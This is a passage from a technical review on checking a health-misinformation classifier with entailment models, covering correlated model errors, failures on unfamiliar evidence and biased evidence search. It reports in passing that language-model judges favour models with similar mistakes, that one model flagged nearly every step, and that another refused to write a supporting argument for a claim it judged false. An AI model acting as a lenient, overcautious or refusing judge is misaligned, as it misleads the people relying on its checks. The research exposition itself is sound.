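A second opinion can also add less information when the classifier chooses the evidence. Suppose a language model wrongly labels the mpox post misleading and cites a sentence about an earlier outbreak in which most infections came from animals. The entailment model receives only that sentence and may classify it as supporting the decision. A more accurate entailment model may not help, because it wouldn't receive the sentence that contradicts the decision either. It is safer to select the evidence with a separate search that doesn't take the decision as input.

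Gorbett and colleagues warn that two models' errors may correlate more when one model judges text that the other generated, as when an entailment model checks a classifier's own explanation.

Some apparent shared errors come from a wrong answer key, which marks two models wrong when both are correct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of questions that ask for rough numerical estimates. The audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error the models shared on each question by only 5.3%, so faulty answers were not the main cause of the shared error. Across four datasets, the errors of different models had correlations of about 0.37 to 0.60.

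### How strongly language models' errors correlate

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, the average was 60%, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a larger collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often.

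This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place, which matters more for an entailment check.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure agreement between models in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure subtracts this chance agreement from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest difference possible. In the right-hand column of the earlier example, the models agree on 84% of posts and would agree on 68% by chance, which gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts different wrong answers as disagreements.

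Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' written answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If entailment models behave the same way, one whose mistakes resemble the classifier's will accept too many of the classifier's wrong decisions.

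The most relevant follow-up tested entailment itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of premise and hypothesis from the MNLI dataset. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen, and the sample deliberately included pairs that people disagreed about. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

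9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same label, that label was right 90.9% of the time. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only a small part of the overlap in errors. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

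Kohli's results also bear on contradictions, which are usually the strongest warning from an entailment check. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors were false "contradiction" labels, although only 16.5% of the sample were actually labeled contradictions. Adding more language models to confirm a contradiction may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably keep their errors from being correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models on choosing the better of two responses. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20 among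 themselves. The correlation between leading and smaller models was only 0.07.

The next table applies several of these correlations to two models that are each wrong 20% of the time. The percentages show the effect of correlation alone and are not results from the studies.

| Pair of models | Error correlation | Agreed decisions that are right | Classifier errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading and a smaller model, choosing between responses | 0.07 | 93% | 74% |
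| Open-weight models, judging claims in writing | 0.25 | 89% | 60% |
| Language models, judging entailment | 0.39 | 87% | 49% |
| Leading models from different companies, choosing between responses | 0.56 | 85% | 35% |

A low error correlation isn't enough if the second model is often wrong. When Hossain and colleagues added smaller models to six leading ones, the group's errors became more independent, and its majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. Gorbett and colleagues likewise found that pairing models from different families lowered one measure of error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because it also depends on each model's error rate.

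How differently two models write may be a better guide to whether they share errors than the company name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program compressed pairs of answers together. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure also chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but groups of five models selected using this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The method needs written answers, so it can't assess an entailment model that outputs only three scores.

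When several models are added, the correlations between pairs may understate how often the whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar failure of voting. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. This favours an entailment check with outside evidence over a second model that repeats the classification.

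Even so, a second model without outside evidence sometimes adds a lot. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports that, on exam questions, OLMo 7B's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.50 for detecting its errors. The improbability of its answers under Qwen 7B, a model of similar size from another family, had an AUROC of 0.90. But when Qwen checked Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. The paper attributes such failures to the two models having similar gaps in knowledge.

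None of these studies measured the correlation between a classifier's errors and those of an entailment model that reads outside evidence. That correlation could be lower than 0.39, because the two models have different tasks and inputs, or higher if the classifier selects the evidence.

### Testing a verdict at fixed confidence

A team can test whether the entailment model is redundant by comparing decisions with the same label and nearly the same confidence. If the entailment model flags wrong decisions more often than right ones within such a group, it adds information beyond the classifier's label and confidence. When there are only two labels, the label and confidence determine all of the classifier's probabilities.

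An overall comparison can mislead. In this invented example, the check simply flags more posts that the classifier finds difficult:

| Classifier's confidence | Right decisions flagged | Wrong decisions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95 of 950 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 0.65 | 260 of 650 (40%) | 140 of 350 (40%) |
| All decisions | 355 of 1,600 (22%) | 145 of 400 (36%) |

At each confidence level, the check flags the same share of errors as of right decisions, so a flag adds no information beyond the classifier's confidence, even though the bottom row shows it flagging 36% of all errors and 22% of all right decisions. If the check instead flagged 30 of the 50 errors made at 0.95, a flag there would add information by lowering the probability that the decision is right from 95% to 76%.

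To run the test, the team needs a random sample of decisions that people have marked right or wrong. It then groups them by label and by narrow confidence band. If the entailment model gives a score, the team can compute the score's AUROC within each band and average the results, weighted by band size. Kalita and Singh did this with ten bands, leaving out any with fewer than five right or five wrong decisions. An average near 0.5 means the score adds little information.

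If the bands are too wide, confidence still varies within them, which can bring back the problem in the bottom row. To avoid bands, the team can fit one logistic rule to the classifier's label and log-odds and another that also includes the verdict, then compare their AUROC on decisions that neither rule has seen. When Kalita and Singh added their perturbation measures to a rule based on the logit gap, the AUROC rose by only 0.003.

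Confident errors are the most valuable to catch but the hardest to collect, because a calibrated classifier makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 decisions at a confidence of 0.95. A detection rate of 60% measured on 50 errors has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish the detection rate from a false alarm rate of 10%, but not to detect a small difference between the two rates. The team can label extra decisions from the high-confidence bands without biasing the comparison within each band, as long as it doesn't select those decisions by the entailment model's verdict.

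A result on COVID-19 posts may not hold for mpox posts. Before an outbreak, the team can simulate a new topic by training the classifier without posts about vaccines and then running the test on those posts. Given the perturbation results, a gain on one kind of shift may not carry over to another, so it is worth trying several held-out topics. Once mpox posts arrive, even a small labelled sample of them is better evidence than any simulation.

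If the entailment model's verdict adds no information, the team can repeat the test on some of the same decisions, using evidence that a person selected without seeing the classifier's decision. If the verdict now separates right decisions from wrong ones, the problem was probably the evidence search. If it still doesn't, the more likely causes are the wording of the claim and the entailment model itself.

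## How entailment models behave on unfamiliar text

An entailment model that checks a health classifier is also a classifier, and text about a new outbreak can differ as much from its training data as from the health classifier's. Much of that training data consists of short premises paired with hypotheses that people wrote for them. A live check instead pairs a claim with search results, which may be about another disease, cover only part of the claim or run to thousands of words. Studies of all three situations have found serious errors. Entailment models often predict support or contradiction where there is none, and on long documents they miss support that is there.

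### Evidence about something else

Entailment datasets usually assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same situation. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, call this assumption reference determinacy. In one of their examples, the premise is that a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five people who labelled the pair chose contradiction, which is right only if both sentences describe the same road at the same time. Otherwise the pair is probably neutral.

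Such labels give a model little training in recognizing whether two texts concern the same thing. For example, if the claim is "Mpox spreads mainly through skin contact" and the search returns "It spreads mainly through coughs and sneezes" from a page about flu, the entailment model may label the pair a contradiction, even though the sentence has no bearing on mpox.

To measure this problem, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues built a test set called RefNLI. They took claims from FEVER and VitaminC, searched Wikipedia for each one, and ran an existing entailment model on every sentence in the top ten passages. They kept sentences from the wrong page that the model had labelled entailment or contradiction, and labelled a random sample of 1,143 by hand. Only 103 supported or contradicted the claim, while 905 were neutral and 135 were ambiguous, for example because "he" might or might not be the person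 in the claim.

After fine-tuning on five entailment datasets, T5-large, a mid-sized language model, found 92% of the real contradictions in these pairs, but 84% of its contradiction verdicts were wrong. It found 89% of the real entailments, but 74% of its entailment verdicts were wrong. With other combinations of training data, at least 77% of its contradiction verdicts were wrong, as were 37% to 87% of its entailment verdicts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model given eight worked examples, did better, but 63% of its contradiction verdicts and 43% of its entailment verdicts were wrong.

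An ordinary check should have lower error rates than those on RefNLI, because RefNLI contains only pairs that one entailment model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction, usually wrongly. But the errors will probably be in the same direction, towards false contradictions. When Chen, Malaviya and colleagues ran that model on FEVER claims paired with all the sentences from wrong pages, it predicted contradiction much more often than entailment. Kohli tested nine language models on MNLI, and they also leaned towards false contradictions on the pairs they all got wrong.

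This bias weakens a contradiction, the check's strongest evidence that a decision is wrong. In the earlier invented example, the check returned a contradiction for 3% of right decisions and 50% of wrong ones, so a contradiction lowered a confidence of 0.90 to 0.35. If irrelevant pages raised the 3% to 20%, a contradiction should lower the same confidence only to 0.78. A system that kept the old weights would reject many decisions that were probably right.

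### Evidence that doesn't settle the claim

A page can also be on the right topic but not contain enough information to verify the claim, as in "Researchers are studying how often mpox spreads through skin contact." Fact-checking datasets need examples like this for the label "not enough information", and dataset makers often create these examples artificially. Some attach a fixed placeholder to the claim instead of evidence, and others attach an unrelated passage.

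Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, tested what a model learns from each kind of example. They worked mainly with scientific claims from SciFact. They kept the supported and refuted claims comparable and changed only the evidence for the "not enough information" examples. The three easy kinds of evidence were placeholders, unrelated passages, and sentences from a predictable position in a document. The two hard kinds were passages that shared many words with the claim, and sentences from a cited abstract that didn't settle the claim.

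Models trained on placeholders recognised every placeholder in the test data and none of the hard examples. This held for three encoders, each trained five times. The table shows how one of these encoders, DeBERTa, did on 54 hard examples after different kinds of training. Two people had confirmed that the evidence in all 54 was insufficient.

| "Not enough information" examples used in training | Hard examples recognised |
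|---|---|
| Placeholders | 0% |
| Sentences from a predictable position | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| All three easy kinds | 18% |
| Passages with many shared words | 69% |
| Cited but insufficient sentences | 68% |
| Both hard kinds | 77% |
| All five kinds | 92% |

The table covers only 54 examples, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0% and 92% is far too large to be chance. The models trained on easy examples mostly labeled insufficient evidence as support. For example, after training on unrelated passages, DeBERTa labeled 57% of the hard examples as supported and 21% as refuted. False support is more dangerous than false contradiction because it lets a wrong decision pass the check.

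A confidence threshold on the entailment model wouldn't have helped much, because the model was confident in its wrong answers. After placeholder training, DeBERTa gave "not enough information" an average probability of 1.3% on the hard examples.

Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Without any extra training, it correctly labelled 96% of the hard examples "not enough information", partly because it overused that label. It chose the label for 45% of all test items, when it was correct for about 35%. Fine-tuning on placeholders cut its score on the hard examples to 1%, so the training had removed an existing ability. Fine-tuning on all five kinds of example gave 86%, and the model then used the label about as often as it should.

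Most off-the-shelf entailment models are probably less extreme than the placeholder-trained ones, because people wrote the neutral hypotheses in datasets such as MNLI. Those hypotheses still differ from the near misses that a search engine returns, so the "neutral" score can seem reliable on a standard test but be wrong on search results.

### Documents much longer than the training data

With very long premises, an entailment model's main error is to return a neutral verdict when the text supports the claim. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which 21 teams built systems to judge real claims using evidence from the web. Most systems wrote questions about each claim and answered them from the documents they found. To check whether the documents supported these answers, the organisers ran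 an off-the-shelf entailment model with each document as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis.

For most teams, around 80% of the verdicts were neutral. The organisers then looked at 20 neutral or contradiction verdicts for each of the top four teams. The winning team had copied its answers directly from the documents, so the documents supported all 20. For the other three teams, the documents supported 19, 17 and 12 answers. In total, the entailment model had missed support in 68 of 80 cases, or 85%.

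Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggest that document length was a major cause. The winning team's documents averaged more than 4,000 words, compared with about 50 for the premises in ANLI, one of the datasets the entailment model was trained on. Another possible cause is that an answer such as "No" or a bare number isn't a complete claim without its question. The organisers didn't test the two causes separately.

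Adding a few extra words to the premise lowers accuracy only slightly. Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, report tests of BERT, an older encoder, trained for entailment on MNLI. Its accuracy was 84.4% on ordinary pairs and 82.3% when the premise ended with "and true is true" repeated five times. That adds only 20 words, whereas the AVeriTeC documents were dozens of times longer than the training premises.

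If neutral verdicts were as common as in AVeriTeC, a system that treats them as missing answers would get no help from the check on about four in five decisions.

### Shortcuts in the claim and the evidence

Entailment models learn shortcuts, such as guessing the label from the hypothesis alone. People asked to write a contradiction often just add a word such as "not" or "never", so a model can learn to associate these words with contradiction whatever the premise is.

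Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, measured how much models rely on the hypothesis and on the premise. On SNLI, a standard three-label entailment dataset, a model given only the hypothesis was 59.8% accurate, and a model given only the premise was 33.7% accurate, about the same as guessing. Shao then paired each hypothesis with the premise from a different item but kept the original label. If a model ignored the premise, this swap wouldn't change its accuracy.

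Swapping the premises in SNLI lowered accuracy by 26 to 37 percentage points in four different models, so they did use the premise, even though the hypothesis alone revealed much about the correct label. On FEVER, swapping the evidence lowered accuracy by 63 to 68 points. It's important to test the model one plans to use, because a simple classifier based on word frequencies lost no accuracy on SNLI after the swap. That result alone would have suggested that the evidence didn't matter.

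When Shao replaced the FEVER evidence with random evidence, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, so it evidently detected that the evidence was irrelevant. But the models that Qiu and colleagues trained on easy examples failed on evidence that was on topic but insufficient, so handling random evidence correctly isn't enough. A team could run the swap twice on its own entailment model, once with random pages and once with pages that a person has judged to be on topic but insufficient. The verdicts should become neutral in both cases.

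A hypothesis shortcut could be a particular problem for an entailment check because the hypothesis often comes from a template. If the phrase "It is false that" makes the model more likely to predict contradiction regardless of the evidence, it will do so for every "misleading" decision, and the false alarm rate will be higher for that label than for "accurate". Using the post's own statement as the hypothesis for both labels removes this difference.

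Another shortcut is to treat shared words as evidence of entailment. Delbari and Pilehvar tested models for this with HANS, a dataset in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. For example, "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" doesn't entail "The artist slept." BERT was right on 97.7% of the pairs with entailment but only 32.4% of the others. RoBERTa, a somewhat stronger encoder, scored 98.7% and 50.1%.

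An entailment model that relies on word overlap could treat the correction "Experts deny that the vaccine causes mpox" as support for "The vaccine causes mpox".

Even meaningless additions to the hypothesis can greatly reduce accuracy. Adding "and false is not true" reduced BERT's accuracy to 56%, and "and true is true" reduced it to 59%. BERT and RoBERTa are old models, and the newer entailment models in common use are probably less fragile. Still, these results are another reason to try several wordings of a claim.

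### Equal test scores, unequal behaviour

A good score on a standard entailment dataset is a poor guide to how a model will behave on other data. *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2021) showed this with entailment models used directly as classifiers, as in the BTZSC benchmark. Ma, Yao and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI five times with different settings and random seeds, and kept the models that did about equally well on held-out MNLI data.

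| Test data | Worst of five models | Best of five models |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held-out data | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Topics of questions on Yahoo | 26.9% | 50.2% |
| Topics of news articles | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 66.1% | 70.9% |

Choosing among these models by their MNLI scores would effectively be choosing at random. The gap also varied widely by task, from about 5 points on movie reviews to 28 on news topics. The 2025 paper *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, which studied more recent language models, also concludes that a fair evaluation needs several unfamiliar test sets because performance varies so much between them.

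It wasn't clear that the entailment training had helped. BERT's original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another. Ma and colleagues used that ability directly, with no entailment data, and got 53.1% on the Yahoo questions and 81.3% on the voice requests, beating the best entailment-trained model on both. Scrambling the words also made little difference to accuracy on news topics. That may be reasonable for sorting topics, since "goal" and "striker" identify a sports article in any order. But word order matters when checking whether a page supports a claim, so success at sorting topics is weak evidence that a model can check claims.

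Delbari and Pilehvar offer a partial explanation for the variation. An entailment model has an encoder, which turns the two texts into a long list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into a label. They left the encoder unchanged after its MNLI training and fitted a new linear output layer to labelled data from each unfamiliar dataset. The results for BERT were:

| Test data | Original output layer | New output layer | New layer fitted to random labels |
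|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |
| HANS | about 65% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
| SICK, everyday descriptions | 56.4% | 87.4% | 60.0% |

The encoder's representations apparently distinguished the cases, but the original output layer's decision boundaries were in the wrong place. In one comparison, two training runs scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS with their original output layers, and both reached about 95% with new ones. So the runs had learned similar representations and differed mainly in how their output layers mapped these to labels.

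This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the encoder understood the new examples. HANS is synthetic, so the new layer may have learned to recognise the patterns used to generate it. The comparison with random labels rules out simple memorisation but not this possibility. The result also doesn't hold for every task. When Delbari and Pilehvar did the same with a model trained to detect paraphrases, the new layer reached only 61.4% on a difficult dataset, compared with 57.2% for random labels.

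Whether the new layer is practical for a health check depends on how many labels it needs. HANS has 30,000 pairs and SICK about 10,000, far more than anyone would have early in an outbreak. Fitting one layer should need much less data than retraining the whole model, but Delbari and Pilehvar didn't test how much less.

### Small entailment models and large language models as judges

A large language model can serve as the entailment model if the prompt contains the evidence and the claim. It can process long documents, and its training text is far more varied than MNLI. However, it may judge whether the claim is true instead of whether the evidence supports it.

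In *INTEGROUND*, Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested models on claims that need several pieces of evidence. They gave each model the complete evidence, the complete evidence plus distractions, only part of the evidence, or uninformative evidence. For the claim "Northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer", one set of evidence contained only "The northern hemisphere is a kind of hemisphere of earth". The entailment model correctly predicted no entailment, but Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet both classified the claim as supported, presumably because they had already learned in training that it was true.

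The first two columns of results below are simple averages over four datasets. The last column covers only EntailmentBank, a set of science facts, where the problem was worst. Random guessing would score 50% throughout.

| Model | Accepts complete evidence | Rejects incomplete evidence | Rejects incomplete evidence for science facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (NLI-xlarge) | 68% | 90% | 79% |
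| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 70% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79% | 59% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 57% | 27% |

Most of the language models accepted more of the complete evidence than the entailment model did, but also much more of the incomplete evidence. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was as strict as the entailment model on average and missed even more real support. Adding distracting sentences to complete evidence had little effect on the results for any of these models.

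The low scores on science facts probably exaggerate the problem. The complete evidence for the sunlight claim includes the statement "A hemisphere of earth is a kind of place." Evidence that lacks only this sentence counts as incomplete, but most people would still accept the claim. Every claim in the test was true or matched a correct answer, so the language models' errors were about whether the evidence supported a claim, not whether the claim was true. The test doesn't measure how often they would judge a false claim to be supported.

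A language model that fills gaps in the text with facts from its training is a less reliable check under distribution shift, because it may have learned the same outdated facts as the classifier.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* reports that Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini were more cautious than people about what a description of a social situation implies, but less cautious than people with shorter, more factual sentences. Health evidence is closer to those factual sentences, though the comparison used only 30 sentences.

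*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of model to check each step a language model takes while answering a question through several searches. A language model first checks that the step is about the right thing and that the retrieved page concerns the same entity, then picks out a relevant quotation. A small entailment model judges whether the quotation entails the step's claim, and the system flags the step if it doesn't. When a step gives the final answer and the language model finds no quotation for it, the entailment model checks the claim against evidence from earlier steps instead. The entity check directly addresses the problem that RefNLI exposed.

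On 181 human-labelled steps, the combined system scored an F1 of 72.0 at finding unsupported steps. A version that used the language model GPT-4.1-mini at every stage scored 70.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither score is very informative on its own, because about 59% of the steps were unsupported and flagging every step would give an F1 of about 74.

Ji and colleagues make a different argument for the combination. Removing any part of the combined system lowered its score, while removing three of the four parts they tested in the GPT-4.1-mini version raised that version's score. They conclude that the language model's stages had been masking each other's mistakes. With so few steps, some of these changes could also be due to chance.

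They also tried a newer model, GPT-5-mini, at every stage. It flagged about 95% of the steps, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported steps) was no better than guessing. Flagging too many steps is the opposite of the error most language models made in the INTEGROUND test. Any of several stages in this system can flag a step, so an overcautious model has several chances to reject a good one.

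The language models in INTEGROUND date from 2024. The best current models are much more capable and could have very different error rates, but the GPT-5-mini result suggests that a newer judge may not be well balanced. A judge's strictness seems to depend on both the model and the system around it. A team can measure it by taking claims with complete evidence, removing an essential piece of that evidence, and counting how often the verdict changes.

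### What the remedies gained

The largest gain came from training on all five kinds of "not enough information" examples, which raised DeBERTa's score on hard examples from 0% to 92%. A health platform already has candidates for such examples, because every search about a COVID-19 post returns passages that share words with the claim but don't settle it. Someone has to read these passages before they are used for training. When Qiu and colleagues checked 250 candidate examples by hand, 27 supported or refuted the claim, or were ambiguous or invalid.

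However, the training and test claims came from the same field, so the gain shows that a model can learn to recognise insufficient evidence, but not that it will still do so when the topic changes. Scores still differed between kinds of evidence, even after training on all of them.

Filtering the training data takes less effort but achieved less. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues removed entailment and contradiction examples whose premise and hypothesis shared few words, since these are most likely to depend on the assumption that both describe the same situation. The share of neutral pairs that the model correctly labelled rose from 54% to 69%. But 80% of its contradiction verdicts were still wrong, down from 84%, and it detected fewer of the real contradictions. They didn't test whether the filter strengthens the overlap shortcut, which it could do because the premise and hypothesis share words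 in all the remaining entailment examples.

Ma and colleagues tried three training methods designed to remove shortcuts. All three raised accuracy on HANS, a test designed to expose such shortcuts, from 53% to between 65% and 67%. None improved the classification of Yahoo questions or news articles, and one lowered scores on both by almost 6 points.

Using data from the target task to choose between models worked better. When Ma and colleagues used some labelled Yahoo questions to pick the best version from each training run, accuracy on other Yahoo topics ranged from 44.2% to 51.7%, compared with 26.9% to 50.2% without them. The two ranges come from different sets of topics, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the worst case improved a lot. This method needs labels only to choose a model, not to train one. For a health check, one could run several off-the-shelf entailment models on a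 small set of labelled mpox claims and keep the best.

A small entailment model can also make a language model stricter. When Cheng and colleagues added the entailment model's verdict to the prompt, the language models got better at rejecting incomplete and uninformative evidence, but they also rejected more evidence that was complete. This is sensible if false support is the main worry, but it could make things worse if moderators are already overloaded with false alarms.

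When there are no labelled examples from the new topic, a language model could generate some. Given pages about mpox, it would write claims that each page supports, contradicts or merely touches on, and label them. Fine-tuning on these pairs would expose the entailment model to the new vocabulary. The placeholder experiment shows how this could go wrong. The entailment model might learn an artificial pattern in the generated neutral examples, then fail to recognise when a real page has too little evidence to settle a claim. Before using the adapted model, a team should test it on real search results that a person has labelled. A few dozen are enough to expose a failure as complete as the one with placeholders.

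## When the evidence misleads

Even a perfect entailment model can give misleading results if the evidence it receives is a poor guide to the decision. The classifier may quote words that didn't affect its decision, or a search may return only evidence that supports the decision. An adversary may also have written the text to fool both models.

### Support and cause

If the classifier is a language model, the system can prompt it to quote the words behind its decision. Suppose it receives the post "Officials confirmed on Monday that mpox can spread through skin contact." It labels the post accurate and quotes "mpox can spread through skin contact". A health agency's page entails that statement, so the decision passes the check, and the label is correct. But if the classifier relies on news style, as in the earlier example, its decision depended on "Officials confirmed on Monday", and it would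 also label "Officials confirmed on Monday that antibiotics cure mpox" accurate.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's reliance on a spurious cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments with image classifiers in which plausibility did not predict faithfulness. One training method could make the classifiers more robust to a misleading shortcut while making explanations of their decisions less faithful.

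*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) distinguishes three properties of an explanation: whether its words come from the input, whether they support the label, and whether they caused the decision. An entailment check tests only for support. That is enough to judge a single decision if the evidence comes from an outside source, because the agency's page would contradict the antibiotics post whatever the classifier had relied on. But predicting how the classifier will do on next month's posts requires knowing what caused its decisions, and a long run of decisions that pass the check doesn't reveal that.

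One can test whether the quoted words caused the label by running the classifier again without them. An unchanged label suggests that the decision didn't depend on them, but a post may contain two phrases that are each sufficient, so removing one changes nothing even though the classifier uses both. One can also run the classifier on the quoted words alone to see whether they are enough to produce the label. Neither test is conclusive, because a post with words missing is unfamiliar text, which may change the label for unrelated reasons.

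Another approach is to give the classifier only the evidence. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, built a system in which one component selects sentences from a document and a second predicts the label from those sentences alone. They assume that this makes the explanation faithful, which is reasonable for the second component but doesn't explain why the first component selected those sentences.

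Yeo and colleagues tested their system's evidence selection by adding a distracting sentence to the start of each document. The sentence resembled the claim but was about a different person and subject. Their system selected it 32% of the time on FEVER and 67% of the time on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. An older method selected it every time on FEVER and 93% of the time on MultiRC.

The same system uses an entailment model to check the predicted label, in case the data has shifted. It ignores the neutral scores, averages the others over the selected sentences, and multiplies each label's probability by the result. This raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on FEVER, 0.2 on MultiRC and 2.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. These gains come from ordinary test data, so they don't show that the rule helps under shift. The entailment model had also helped to shape the selections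 it was checking, because the selecting component was trained on data in which a sentence was marked as evidence only if the entailment model's output for it was consistent with the correct label.

### Searching for support

A large collection of text usually contains support for either label. If the health classifier labels a post misleading and the system searches for pages that support that label, it will often find one even if the decision is wrong. Finding support is informative only if the search would usually have found none for a wrong decision.

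The invented rates below show the benefit of searching for evidence for both labels, as suggested earlier. A search for evidence for only the classifier's chosen label succeeds for 95% of right decisions and 60% of wrong ones, so finding it raises confidence in the decision only from 0.90 to 0.93. Searching for both labels splits those successes into two very different groups, decisions with evidence for only the chosen label and decisions with evidence for both.

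| What the two searches find | Share of right decisions | Share of wrong decisions | A confidence of 0.90 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the decision only | 70% | 10% | 0.98 |
| Support for both labels | 25% | 50% | 0.82 |
| Support for the rival only | 2% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Nothing useful | 3% | 10% | 0.73 |

With the one-sided search, the system would assign 0.93 to both of the first two rows, making it underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second.

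In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) measured how much slanting a search for or against a claim changes its results. They used a fact-checking system in which a language model first writes an imaginary article about the claim, then searches for real text that resembles it. For each of 500 claims, they had the model write one article supporting the claim, one refuting it and one balanced. Only 42% of all the documents found with either the supporting or the refuting article turned up in both searches.

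The final verdicts were still fairly stable, which suggests that a biased search does less damage than the difference in documents implies. But the verdict model in that system chose among several labels after reading the evidence. A check that looks only for the highest entailment score lacks this protection. Bakke and Heggelund also found that the language model sometimes refused to write a supporting article for a claim it treated as false. A system that uses a language model to argue both sides should therefore confirm that the model produced both queries.

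The explanation for a wrong decision may contain evidence for another label. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify about 100,000 texts, including film reviews and news articles, and explain its decisions. Patil used a simple word-based classifier to identify the words that counted for or against a label. When the language model was wrong, its explanations mentioned more of the words that counted against the label it had chosen.

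Part of this pattern may come from the method. In one passage, Patil defines the contradicting words relative to the simple classifier's label. If the language model is wrong and the simple classifier is right, an explanation of the wrong label will naturally mention words that count against the right one. The experiment also measures agreement with an outside list of cues, so it can't show which words caused the decision.

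### Keeping both sides of the evidence

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a systematic way to keep both supporting and contradicting evidence. An entailment model scores every passage for support and for contradiction, and each score has its own threshold. To set the support threshold, the method takes labelled claims and records, for each claim, the highest score among the passages that truly support it. For a 90% target, it uses a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. It sets the contradiction threshold the same way.

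For a new claim, the system keeps every passage that passes either threshold. If only one side has passages, that side determines the verdict. If both sides have passages, the one with the higher top score determines the verdict, but the system can abstain when the gap is small. If neither side has passages, the system abstains.

One example is the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The system puts the first in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set, so a reviewer can see the conflict, which a search for supporting evidence alone would have hidden.

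The thresholds guarantee that a set will contain at least one true piece of evidence at the chosen rate, if such evidence is among the passages and the new claims resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee holds even with a poor entailment model, but a poor model may need a threshold so lenient that the sets fill with irrelevant passages. On VitaminC, the share of claims with true evidence in the set stayed within 3.0 percentage points of the target for support and 5.4 for refutation. On FEVER, whose claims differed from the labelled ones, the share fell up to 12.7 points below the target.

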